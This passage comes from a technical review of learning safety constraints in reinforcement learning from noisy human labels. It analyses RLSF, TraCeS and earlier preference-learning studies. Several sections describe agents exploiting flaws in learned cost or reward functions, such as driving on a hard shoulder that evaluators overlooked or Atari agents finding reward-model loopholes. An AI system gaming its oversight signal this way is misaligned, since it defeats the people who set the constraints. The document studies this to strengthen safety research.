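*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for any two-class problem. A network trained on enough labels learns $\tilde c$, not $c$. If evaluators miss 30% of unsafe steps and raise false alarms on 10% of safe ones, the network gives unsafe steps a value of 0.7 and safe steps a value of 0.1. If $m+f=1$, every step gets the same value and the labels contain no information about safety.

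RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, then cuts at one half. When every step is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, unsafe steps have a value of $1-m$ and safe steps a value of $f$, so the cut separates them perfectly as long as the error rates $m$ and $f$ are both below one half.

When $c$ lies between 0 and 1, the cut stays in the right place only if the two error rates are equal. With $m=0.3$ and $f=0$, a step needs a true probability above 0.71 to count as unsafe, so the learned cost function treats a step with a 60% chance of being unsafe as safe. Poyiadzi and colleagues propose a test for such unequal errors. An expert picks items that are equally likely to belong to either class, and the researcher checks whether the trained classifier gives them a probability near 0.5. In this example, the classifier would give them 0.35. Poyiadzi and colleagues admit that such items may be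 hard to find.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the result to error rates that vary from item to item. The cut at one half still works if, for each item, a miss and a false alarm would be equally likely and the error rate is below one half. Any other cut has to be adjusted for the errors. For example, a cautious engineer might want to treat a step as unsafe if there is even a 10% chance of danger. With an error rate of 20%, the right cut on the noisy values is $0.1+0.2\times(1-0.2)$, or 0.26. If the engineer kept the cut at 0.1, every step would be classified as unsafe, because even perfectly safe steps are labeled "unsafe" 20% of the time. To find the right cut, the engineer needs to know the error rate, and if it varies, the rate for each kind of step.

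Some methods don't cut at all and instead add up the network's values over a run. This soft cost is much more fragile. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that a similar kind of noise leaves the most probable class unchanged but makes the predicted probabilities less certain on average, and a sum of probabilities includes all of that distortion. Without discounting, a run of $T$ steps with a true cost of $J$ has an average measured cost of

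$$\hat J=fT+(1-m-f)\,J.$$

With $m=0.3$ and $f=0$, each unsafe step counts as only 0.7, so a policy held to a measured cost of 40 can have a true cost of $40/0.7$, or about 57. False alarms have the opposite effect, and they add up over the whole run. The table shows both effects for runs of 1,000 steps and a threshold of 40.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Measured cost of a perfectly safe run | True cost allowed |
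|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| 30% | 0% | 0 | 57 |
| 0% | 1% | 10 | 30 |
| 2% | 2% | 20 | 21 |
| 30% | 1% | 10 | 43 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | None: no policy can meet the threshold |

If labels are flipped at the same rate in both directions, a 2% rate halves the true cost that the agent may incur, and a 10% rate makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. An experimenter who tests a soft cost only with such flips will therefore see an overly cautious policy. But if human evaluators mostly miss hazards, the same method could produce a policy that is too dangerous, and this test would not reveal the problem.

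### Does RLSF's safety guarantee survive?

According to RLSF's corollary, a policy that stays within the threshold on the learned cost also does so on the true cost. The proof relies on no unsafe step ever appearing in a segment labelled safe. If evaluators can miss hazards, the gap between the learned cost $c_*$ and the true cost $c$ has two parts:

$$J_{c_*}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{I}[c=0,\ c_*=1]\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{I}[c=1,\ c_*=0]\Big].$$

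The first sum counts safe steps with a false cost, and the second counts unsafe steps with no cost. Chirra and colleagues drop the second sum because perfect labels make it zero. If that sum can be positive, the learned cost may be lower than the true cost, and the guarantee no longer follows.

However, a few misses don't necessarily make it positive. If evaluators miss unsafe segments at a uniform rate $m$, a share $m$ of an unsafe step's appearances will be in segments labelled safe. With unlimited data, the network's estimated probability that the step is safe converges to $m$. As long as $m$ is below one half, the step still gets a cost of 1, so the corollary holds under more labelling error than its proof suggests.

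In a real, finite data set, an unsafe step may appear in only a few labelled segments. If more than half of those segments have the wrong label, RLSF gives the step no cost. The next table gives the chance of this happening, assuming that evaluators judge each segment independently.

| Miss rate | 1 labelled segment | 5 labelled segments | 25 labelled segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | Under 0.001% |
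| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |

The number of segments matters here, not the number of steps, because one miss mislabels every unsafe step in that segment. Menon and colleagues prove a general bound with a similar implication for equal error rates. A classifier's excess error on the true labels is at most $1/(1-2\rho)$ times its excess error on the noisy labels, where $\rho$ is the error rate on the hardest item. This factor is 1.7 when $\rho$ is 20% and 10 when it is 45%.

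The bottom row of the table shows the serious case, in which evaluators miss a hazard more than half the time. RLSF then gives the hazard a cost of zero, and more labels only make that outcome more certain. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls errors "class-preserving" if the most likely noisy label at every point is also the most likely true one. Errors are not class-preserving when most evaluators overlook a hazard, but a low average error rate can hide this. Suppose close passes behind a cyclist make up a tenth of all hazards, and evaluators miss 60% of them but only 10% of other hazards. The average miss rate is 15%, yet RLSF would treat every such pass as safe.

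A better training method can't fix this from the labels alone. If evaluators call a close pass safe 60% of the time, the labels look the same whether the evaluators are missing a hazard or correctly approving the 60% of passes that are harmless. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a more general result: when label error rates depend on both the item and its true label, the worst-case excess error of any method has a floor proportional to the average label error rate. Ordinary training already comes as close to that floor as possible. Doing better requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

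Because RLSF labels whole segments, a hazard's miss rate also depends on what else happens in the same segment. An untrained agent might pass too close to a cyclist and then leave the road within one ten-second segment. An evaluator who noticed only the second mistake would still correctly label the segment unsafe. Once the agent had learned to stay on the road, the close pass would occur alone, and the same evaluator would label the segment safe. The miss rate for close passes would therefore rise during training, even if the evaluator remained just as observant.

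### False alarms and excess caution

False alarms can't break the corollary, because they only add costs. But they make RLSF's existing overcaution worse. Suppose that a safe state appears in unsafe segments 45% of the time. With perfect labels, that is less than half, so the state correctly gets no cost. Now let evaluators miss 5% of unsafe segments and raise false alarms on 20% of safe ones. The share of the state's segments with an "unsafe" label becomes

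$$0.45\times0.95+0.55\times0.2=0.5375.$$

That is more than half, so the learned cost function now treats the state as unsafe. With these error rates, it wrongly assigns a cost to any safe state that appears in unsafe segments more than 40% of the time. The threshold would be 50% with perfect labels.

Longer segments probably produce more false alarms because they contain more moments that might worry an evaluator. If each safe step independently had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, evaluators would wrongly reject 39% of safe 500-step segments. This weakens one of RLSF's main attractions, which is that labelling long segments saves human effort.

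Misses can also improve the learned cost. In the invented driving counts used earlier to illustrate RLSF, approaching a slower car was harmless but got a false cost because it appeared in unsafe segments 70% of the time. If evaluators missed 30% of unsafe segments at random, only 49% of the segments containing it would be labeled unsafe. That is less than half, so the false cost would disappear. Truly unsafe steps would still be labeled unsafe 70% of the time and keep their cost. With unlimited data, a somewhat careless evaluator could produce a more accurate cost function than an oracle. This works only if the misses are random, because a hazard that evaluators miss more than half the time would lose its cost too.

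### Errors that never get a second look

Random misses cancel out only if the evaluator sees the same kind of state repeatedly. RLSF shows the evaluator trajectories that contain enough novel states, and a state stops being novel once the evaluator has labelled it. Familiar states can still get new labels when they appear in one of these trajectories, because the evaluator labels every segment. Steady driving in lane will therefore be labelled many times, but a rare hazard may be labelled only once. If the miss rate is 30%, there is then a 30% chance that RLSF assigns the hazard no cost.

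Chirra and colleagues argue that costs that are too low get corrected, because the policy visits those states and receives feedback. This should work for unlabelled states, but it is less convincing for states with a wrong label. Suppose the evaluator missed a risky overtake, and the agent has since learned to overtake that way on every trip. The manoeuvre is now familiar, so the evaluator sees these trips again only if they contain enough novel states elsewhere. Such states become scarcer as the policy settles, so the agent could keep repeating the error without further review.

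The method also counts similar states as one, so it may not distinguish a car passing a cyclist with a metre to spare from one passing with half a metre. In that case, once an evaluator has seen the wider pass, the closer and more dangerous one would not count as novel.

In tasks with many state variables, trajectories might keep qualifying for a long time, which would reduce the problem. The oracle experiments can't show how serious the problem is, because an oracle's labels never need rechecking.

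### How TraCeS learns a constraint

TraCeS, which Low and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, estimates the probability that a trajectory is still acceptable and turns this into a soft cost, whereas RLSF uses a hard cut. The analysis above therefore suggests that wrong labels should affect TraCeS more than RLSF.

Its estimator is a neural network that reads a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what has happened. At each step it produces a factor $\hat P_t$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of the remaining probability of acceptance that survives the step. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the trajectory has not yet violated the constraint:

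$$\hat p_\tau=\prod_{t}\hat P_t.$$

Suppose the factors for four steps are 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.99. The predicted probability of acceptance is their product, 0.29, which is low clearly because of the third step. No factor can exceed 1, so the prediction cannot rise as the trajectory continues. This reflects an assumption that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation.

Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the labels at the checkpoints. Low and colleagues fit the labels directly, whereas Chirra and colleagues used a surrogate loss because products of many factors shrank toward zero. To keep the calculation stable, TraCeS adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying them, and sets a minimum value for each factor.

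Each step's cost is then $\tilde C_t=-\log\hat P_t$, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.01 for the four steps in the example. If the engineer wants at least a share $d$ of trajectories to be acceptable, the threshold is $-\log d$, which is 0.105 for the 90% that Low and colleagues chose. PPO-Lagrangian can use the learned cost and this threshold like any other constraint. Because the network keeps a running summary, the same action can have a higher cost after several earlier lapses than at the start of a run.

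This constraint is stricter than the 90% requirement. Suppose nine trajectories in ten have a predicted probability of acceptance of 1, and the tenth has 0.1. The average is 0.91, which satisfies the requirement, but the average learned cost is $0.1\times2.30$, or 0.23, more than twice the threshold. By Jensen's inequality, a policy that meets the threshold always meets the 90% requirement according to the estimator's predictions. Whether it does so in reality depends on how accurate those predictions are.

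TraCeS also chooses trajectories for labelling differently. Its network predicts a range of likely values for each step's cost, and the evaluator labels the trajectories whose total cost is most uncertain relative to its average. Evaluators can therefore see a familiar kind of trajectory again if its predicted cost is still uncertain. But if they consistently overlook a hazard, the network may come to predict with high confidence that it is safe, and TraCeS may stop selecting trajectories that contain it.

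### What happened when Low and colleagues flipped labels

To test TraCeS with wrong labels, Low and colleagues flipped each checkpoint label with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%, both before and during policy training. They used 1,000 labelled trajectories per run on four tasks in which simulated robots or cars must keep to a speed limit or stay between boundaries. The true threshold was a cost of 25. The table gives averages over eight random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

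| Measure | Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | None | 16.3 (4.7) | 18.0 (4.7) | 23.0 (4.0) | 21.4 (4.8) |
| True cost | 5% | 15.9 (7.8) | 33.9 (20.6) | 21.0 (4.0) | 17.8 (3.1) |
| True cost | 10% | 24.4 (14.1) | 27.3 (29.2) | 18.8 (8.4) | 11.7 (6.7) |
| True cost | 20% | 17.2 (18.9) | 49.0 (55.2) | 25.8 (15.0) | 27.4 (35.7) |
| Reward | None | 2,522 (150) | 1,426 (123) | 494 (63) | 566 (6) |
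| Reward | 5% | 2,607 (218) | 1,344 (90) | 469 (43) | 544 (40) |
| Reward | 10% | 2,293 (434) | 1,373 (119) | 364 (105) | 532 (46) |
| Reward | 20% | 2,346 (375) | 1,310 (155) | 310 (90) | 457 (149) |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise. With up to 10% of labels flipped, they write, the cost stays "near or below the unknown threshold in all tasks". At 20%, they report a modest increase on some tasks but nothing catastrophic. Most of the averages support this. At 5% and 10%, the average cost was below 25 on every task except Hopper. Even Hopper's worst average, 49.0, is small compared with a real failure on that task, where their simpler baseline method averaged 487 with the same number of labels and none flipped.

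Hopper's average cost, however, was 36% over the threshold with 5% of labels flipped and almost double the threshold with 20% flipped. In a separate test without flipped labels, Low and colleagues lowered the required share of acceptable trajectories from 90% to 50%. Hopper's cost rose to 49.1, about as high as with 20% of labels flipped.

The standard deviations are a bigger problem for the claim. For cost, they were below 5 on every task with no flips but ranged from 15 to 55 with 20% flipped, so the result of a single training run became much harder to predict. At the 20% level, at least one Ant run must have broken the constraint, even though the average cost was only 17.2. If all eight runs had costs between 0 and 25, that average would allow a standard deviation of at most about 12, and the reported one is 18.9. At least one run must also have broken the constraint on each of the other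 three tasks, because their average costs exceeded 25. A good average over eight runs therefore doesn't ensure that an engineer who trains and deploys a single policy will get a safe one.

The large spread also makes individual differences unreliable. Hopper's cost was lower with 10% flipped labels than with 5%, almost certainly by chance. With 20% flipped, a rough 95% confidence interval for Hopper's average cost runs from 3 to 95. The data are compatible with both mild and severe harm, so they can't establish robustness.

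The drop in reward is easier to explain. On AntRun, reward fell by 37%, from 494 to 310. Low and colleagues attribute such losses to growing caution, because noisy labels make the predictions more variable, which tightens the learned constraint. Flipped labels may also make the constraint impossible to satisfy. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a perfectly acceptable trajectory is labeled acceptable only 80% of the time. An estimator that learned these labels exactly would give it a probability of 0.8 and a cost of $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, which is above the threshold of 0.105. No policy could satisfy the constraint, so the penalty on cost would keep rising. With 10% flipped, only a perfect policy could meet the constraint, and only barely. False alarms cause the same problem for any soft cost. An unsatisfiable constraint doesn't explain why Hopper's true cost rose, however.

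### Why random flips are easier than human errors

On Ant, the evaluator labels a 1,000-step trajectory at 50 checkpoints, and the experiment flipped each label independently. With 20% noise, a trajectory that is acceptable throughout gets about 40 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. The estimator assumes that a violation is permanent, so an "unsafe" label between "safe" labels doesn't fit, and the network can largely average it out. But a person who missed a violation at step 300 would probably also give the wrong label at step 320 and every later checkpoint. Those errors would be consistent with each other, so nothing in the trajectory's labels would suggest a mistake.

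When violations are rare, flipping safe and unsafe labels at the same rate produces mostly false alarms. The experiment is therefore also more informative about evaluators who label safe behavior as unsafe than about those who miss hazards.

In another experiment, Low and colleagues raised the script's tolerance from 25 to 50 to check whether TraCeS could learn a different threshold. This experiment can also serve as a test of consistently wrong labels. If 25 is the correct limit, the script labels every trajectory with a cost between 25 and 50 as safe, as a lenient evaluator would.

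| Task | True cost with 20% of labels flipped | True cost with the lenient script |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 17.2 (18.9) | 38.9 (8.2) |
| Hopper | 49.0 (55.2) | 47.9 (12.4) |
| AntRun | 25.8 (15.0) | 43.9 (3.1) |
| CarRun | 27.4 (35.7) | 49.9 (1.8) |

The lenient script supplied 5,000 labelled trajectories per run instead of 1,000, so the comparison isn't exact, but the pattern is clear. Random flips made the cost unpredictable, whereas leniency pushed it well above 25 on all four tasks, with much less variation. TraCeS learned the lenient standard accurately, and Low and colleagues rightly counted these runs as successes because the policies stayed below 50. A researcher who relies on human evaluators and has no true cost function to check against could easily count similar runs as successes even when the evaluators' standard is too loose.

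Neither test covers an evaluator whose standard changes during training. Low and colleagues assume the labelling rule stays reasonably consistent, and acknowledge that drifting standards may require recalibration.

### How optimisation exploits the errors

A learned cost function can be accurate on nearly all labelled behaviour and still produce a dangerous policy, because training favours behaviour that earns high reward at low learned cost. Unsafe behaviour often earns high reward, which is why the agent needs a constraint. If the cost function assigns no cost to such behaviour, training will tend to make it common. Consider an invented example in which a car is stuck behind a slower one.

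| Manoeuvre | Share of labelled data | Seconds saved | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake with plenty of room | 30% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake and cut in sharply | 9% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass on the hard shoulder | 1% | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The learned cost is right for 99% of the labelled data, and only 10% of the manoeuvres in those data are unsafe. But passing on the hard shoulder saves the most time and has a learned cost of zero, so a fully trained agent will do it every time. All of its manoeuvres are then unsafe, and the learned cost is wrong for every one. Because the measured cost is zero, the Lagrange multiplier also falls to zero.

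Random errors can have the same result if there are enough unsafe shortcuts. If there are 50, each with 25 labelled segments and a miss rate of 30%, any one of them has about a 2% chance of ending up with no cost under RLSF's cut. The agent needs only one such shortcut, and if the errors are independent, the chance that there is at least one is about 59%.

When a learned cost function wrongly penalises safe behaviour, the agent avoids that behaviour and loses reward, but the rest of its behaviour becomes no safer. These errors therefore don't offset the hazards that the function wrongly approves. Even if the function contained equal numbers of both kinds, most of the errors the finished policy ran into would be wrongly approved hazards.

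The feedback loop that Chirra and colleagues describe can interrupt this process if the evaluator sees the new behaviour and recognises the danger. If the evaluator first missed the danger by accident, a few more trips along the hard shoulder should correct the error. But if the evaluator doesn't consider the manoeuvre dangerous, or can't see the hazard in the replay, each new trip adds another "safe" label and reinforces the error.

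## What happened when people replaced the script?

Feedback from people worked nearly as well as feedback from a script in the best-known early comparison, from 2017, but the agents were learning to earn reward rather than to stay safe. The evidence on safety is thinner because studies that collected safety labels from people have mostly compared learning methods with one another, rather than comparing people with a script.

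### Comparing clips of robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents that never saw the true reward. An evaluator watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent trained on the reward it predicted. Most evaluators were contractors who didn't know the tasks and got a description of one or two sentences. The researchers also ran the method with an oracle in place of the human evaluators, which picked whichever clip earned more true reward. They scored every agent on the true reward.

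| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human answers per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs per task | 1 with people, 5 with the oracle | 1 with people, 3 with the oracle |
| People compared with the oracle | Between half as efficient and equally efficient; better on Ant | Similar or slightly worse on most games; better on Enduro |

"Half as efficient" means that the agent learned about as much from 700 human answers as from 350 scripted ones. Contractors took only three to five seconds per answer, so no task needed more than about five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. By contrast, labelling the trajectories for a single RLSF run would take a person between eleven and about 2,200 hours, depending on the task.

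On two tasks, agents did better with people's labels than with the oracle's because people judged the clips differently. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run, and the researchers asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward already included a bonus for that, but the bonus turned out to be less useful than the contractors' choices. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which is an example of shaping, or giving credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. The agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained directly on the game's score.

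On most other games, human answers did about as well as scripted answers that were 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could bunch the labels in a narrow part of the game. Mistakes alone could explain a gap of this size. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is wrong with probability $\rho$ carries

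$$1+\rho\log_2\rho+(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of information. A perfect answer carries 1 bit, and one that is wrong 8% of the time carries 0.6, or 40% less. But the uneven pace might explain the gap just as well, and the experiment had no way to separate the two.

In Q\*bert, where a character hops between the tiles of a pyramid, the agent never got past the first level with human labels. The researchers suspect that clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. They found that people generally needed a while to understand what was happening in a short clip, a delay that an oracle doesn't have.

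All these ratios are rough. Training on a learned reward was less stable than ordinary training, so a single run with human feedback could have been lucky or unlucky. On two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers supplied the labels because time was short, and someone who knows the algorithm is not a typical evaluator. On a third task, one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule, and progress became irregular.

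### Mistakes or different goals?

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) investigated why people and the oracle gave different results. The agents first imitated recorded games by an expert player, then learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied either 6,800 or 3,400 answers per game, which would take about nine hours or four and a half at the paper's estimate of 750 answers an hour. The researchers ran each setting three times with the oracle, but only once with the full set of human answers.

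The contractors did better than the oracle in one of the nine games, Beamrider, about equally well in most of the others, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They may have done worse because people, unlike the oracle, can mislabel clips or want something other than a high score. An agent can also score badly because the network fits the labels poorly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, but both problems affect the oracle's runs too.

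To measure the effect of mislabelling, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates. The contractors had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. At those rates, the oracle's errors did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and give no basis for choosing between them. A few wrong answers probably made up a large share of the informative ones.

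The learning method, like the one from 2017, already allowed for some carelessness. It assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. Half of random answers are correct, so this allows for a 5% error rate even on obvious pairs, which is at the low end of the contractors' error rates.

To check whether the contractors' goals differed from the game's, the researchers compared the finished reward networks' predictions with the game's score. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could gain by deliberately dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors had punished deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. They had also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This shaping was meant to encourage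 the agent but trapped it in pointless repetition, whereas shaping had helped in Enduro a year earlier.

Some imprecision in the human feedback didn't matter. In Q\*bert, the network trained on it couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two in short clips, but over 1,000 steps its predictions agreed well with the score.

These results don't fully separate mistakes from differences in goals. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified a mistake. If they counted every answer that contradicted the game's score, the 5% to 10% includes some differences in goals, such as when a contractor deliberately marked down a death. The oracle's errors were also random, whereas contractors probably erred most on confusing clips. The plots of predicted against true reward compare the human network with the oracle's most successful run, which had extra labels that a program generated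 from the expert's games.

People were also slower. The oracle labelled new clips after every round of training, while the contractors did so about every six hours, or every twelve rounds, and the agent kept training on an uncorrected reward function in between. In a separate test, the researchers froze finished reward networks and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their actual scores collapsed. An agent would learn to drive on the hard shoulder in the same way if the learned cost function had overlooked it. A six-hour delay is much milder than a permanent freeze, but it may still have hurt the human runs. Even with regular new labels, predicted reward sometimes rose while the score temporarily fell, especially when the labels were noisy.

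### Moments that count more than others

Both Atari studies assumed that people judge a clip by adding up the reward of every step, with each step counting equally. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces that sum with a weighted one:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(A)-S(B))}},\qquad S=\sum_t w_t\,r_t.$$

The weight $w_t$ lets some moments count more than others, and the reward $r_t$ can depend on what happened earlier in the clip, not just on the current state and action. A neural network learns both from people's choices. This model can represent a person who rejects a ten-second clip because the car nearly hit a cyclist for half a second. A plain sum can do so only if the penalty for that half-second is large enough to outweigh everything else in the clip.

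With preferences from real people, the new method solved a variety of control tasks on which earlier methods failed. This suggests that scripted and human preferences are not interchangeable. Most of B-Pref's simulated teachers compare plain sums of reward, as the earlier methods assume, so a test with those teachers could not have exposed the problem. But the earlier methods might also have failed with scripted preferences on the same clips, because the tasks were hard or the labels too few. To find out, researchers would need to have a script and a group of people judge the same pairs of clips, then train the same method on each set of answers.

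### Blocking unsafe actions

Safety studies with people also go back to 2017. In Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer and then a classifier that replaced the human prevented every catastrophe when the class of catastrophes was simple, without slowing the agent's learning. An ordinary agent without this protection failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier lesson as it trains on newer data. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops seeing examples of it and may forget to avoid it.

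So human labels can be good enough to prevent every catastrophe, at least when researchers do the labelling themselves and know which event to look for. The main obstacle is the amount of human labour.

That problem is still not solved. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning on real robots, existing systems generally rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method trains a second agent to do these jobs and keeps human takeover as a last resort. The human then provides fewer signals, but each one matters more because it comes only after both agents have missed a problem.

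### Safety lessons from imagined behaviour

A person who blocks actions can only react to danger as it arises. ReQueST instead asks people to judge imagined danger, so that the agent needn't cause any. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) as a way to learn from users. A program invents informative behaviour for them to judge, and a model of the environment keeps it realistic. The reward functions learned this way did at least twice as well as those from competing methods. However, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022) that a script supplied the labels. The tests also used only two simple two-dimensional environments, one of them a car-racing game.

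Rahtz and colleagues replaced the script with contractors. Their agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena. In one version, it could fall off a cliff at the edge. In another, two red blocks controlled the reward signal, and the agent was not supposed to touch them. The contractors first steered through the arena themselves, exploring it while trying to stay safe. A network trained on recordings of these sessions learned to predict what the camera would show after any action, and it served as a simulator.

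A contractor then watched clips from the simulator and drew a curve under each one with the mouse. The curve rose as the camera neared an apple and dropped below zero near the cliff or a block. A second network learned the reward from these sketches. The program next looked for imagined runs that this network rated especially high or low, since these were likely to expose errors an agent could exploit, and a contractor drew curves for those too. Finally, the agent entered the real arena, where it repeatedly imagined 128 possible plans, chose the best and carried out the first half of it.

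| Human work | People | Hours | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 20 | 160 | 15,000 runs |
| First round of sketches | 1 | 8 | 500 sketches |
| Second round of sketches | 1 | 2 | 200 sketches |

A standard algorithm that learned from the true reward fell off the cliff more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced the number of unsafe acts during training by a factor of 3 to 20. All the remaining unsafe acts were by contractors who accidentally walked off the edge or touched a block while exploring. The researchers admit that they hadn't tried very hard to prevent this. In the cliff version, the trained ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. The standard agent collected all three, while an agent that moved at random collected one and fell off the cliff in about half its runs.

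The contractors' slips were steering errors, and nobody had called a fall safe. The researchers also repeated the whole procedure with a fresh set of sketches and none of the unsafe recordings, and the finished agent was about as safe as before. The slips were harmful, but the agent did not learn anything wrong from them. Such slips would be more serious in a real car, because the person exploring would actually have the accident.

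How people gave feedback also made a large difference. In another test, the researchers replaced the curves with the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", and the agent barely managed to collect one apple. It got a "good" label only when it ate an apple, which happened in about 10 of the 500 random clips. Even a perfect evaluator could not have given more "good" labels to those clips, so human error did not cause this failure.

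Rahtz and colleagues show that people can supply everything ReQueST needs, but they don't measure how much worse people do than a script. They changed the environment, the form of feedback and the source of the labels together, so comparing their results with the 2019 study can't isolate the effect of replacing the script. Their own main comparison is with a different algorithm. The 15 evaluation runs in each arena also came from the same sketches, so the spread between runs doesn't include differences between people. Another contractor might have drawn the curve below zero sooner, and the agent would then have kept further from the edge.

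ReQueST also learns a single reward function that penalizes danger, rather than learning a separate constraint with a threshold, so enough apples could in principle outweigh a risk. Rahtz and colleagues write that a learned constraint would make an "invaluable comparison".

*Learning Safety Constraints from Simulated and Real Human Feedback* also mentions that the contractors' work was extremely monotonous and that some reported mild motion sickness when the interface lagged. It does not measure whether this made them less careful.

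### One annotator and a falling robot

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with a human annotator on HalfCheetah, the running robot. The robot had to keep its balance for 150 steps, and the annotator labelled each trajectory by whether the robot fell, forwards or backwards, in that time. The researchers compared TraCeS with RLSF and a simpler baseline that estimates a cost for each step and a threshold. Each method used three random seeds, with 100 labelled trajectories per seed. The annotator then watched ten runs of each finished policy, without knowing which method had produced it, and counted the runs without a fall.

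| Method | Runs without a fall | Standard deviation between seeds | Results of the three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% (20 of 30) | 17.0 | 90%, 60%, 50% |
| RLSF | 50.0% (15 of 30) | 8.2 | 60%, 50%, 40% |
| Baseline | 33.3% (10 of 30) | 26.2 | 70%, 20%, 10% |

The paper gives only the averages and standard deviations, but the last column can be worked out from them. Each seed had ten runs, so every result must be a multiple of 10%, and only one set of three such numbers fits each row.

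TraCeS came first, but not convincingly. The baseline's best seed beat two of the three TraCeS seeds, and the lead over RLSF was only five runs out of thirty, which could easily be chance. The small budget may also have hurt RLSF more, since it used an average of 4,349 labelled trajectories on HalfCheetah when a script did the labelling.

These results are hard to compare with the scripted ones because the two tests differed in almost every respect. With an oracle, TraCeS kept HalfCheetah's average cost within the limit, while with a human annotator its robots fell in a third of their runs.

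| | Scripted tests on HalfCheetah | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Keep to a speed limit | Don't fall over |
| Length of a trajectory | 1,000 steps | 150 steps |
| Labelled trajectories per run | 2,749 on average, or 1,000 in the low-budget test | 100 |
| Labels per trajectory | Usually one every 20 steps | One |
| What the agent maximised | Forward speed, within the constraint | Only the learned safety signal |
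| Measure of success | True cost of 25 or less | No fall, according to the annotator |

Any of these differences could explain the falls. In one scripted test, Low and colleagues gave TraCeS a single label at the end of each trajectory instead of one every 20 steps. HalfCheetah's average cost was 50.8, twice the limit, even with 5,000 perfect labels. The trajectories in the human study were much shorter, which makes it easier to find the step that caused a fall, but there were only 100. Scripted labels for the same number of trajectories might have done no better.

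The experiment did not compare the annotator's labels with a program's labels for the same 100 trajectories, though this would have been easy. The program could read the robot's angle from the simulator and decide whether it had fallen. If TraCeS had reached 90% with the program's labels and 67% with the annotator's, over enough seeds, the gap would have shown how much worse it does with human labels on this task. Comparing the two sets of labels would also have shown how often the annotator was wrong.

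Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is more robust than competing methods to "sparse and noisy human feedback". The feedback was sparse, but nobody measured how noisy it was. It is easy to see when a robot topples over, so the annotator may have made very few mistakes. If so, the study tested less noise than the researchers' experiment with flipped labels did.

Switching off the reward also made the task much easier. The agent had no reward drawing it towards behaviour that the learned cost function wrongly treated as safe, and a robot that barely moved could presumably have passed. The study therefore doesn't show whether human labels are good enough to restrain an agent that can earn more reward by breaking the rule.

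The description mentions only one annotator, who apparently both labelled the training data and judged the results. Judging without knowing which method produced a result prevents favouritism but doesn't correct for an unusual standard. If this person didn't count a stumble as a fall, TraCeS would have learned to allow stumbles, and the same person would have approved the result.

### Human labels for driving

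*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) tests a method called PreSa, which also uses human labels, on simulated driving. PreSa learns from a fixed collection of segments. Evaluators say which of two segments does the task better and label each one as safe or unsafe. PreSa uses these answers to adjust the policy directly, whereas most methods would first fit a reward function and a cost function to them and then train a policy on those functions.

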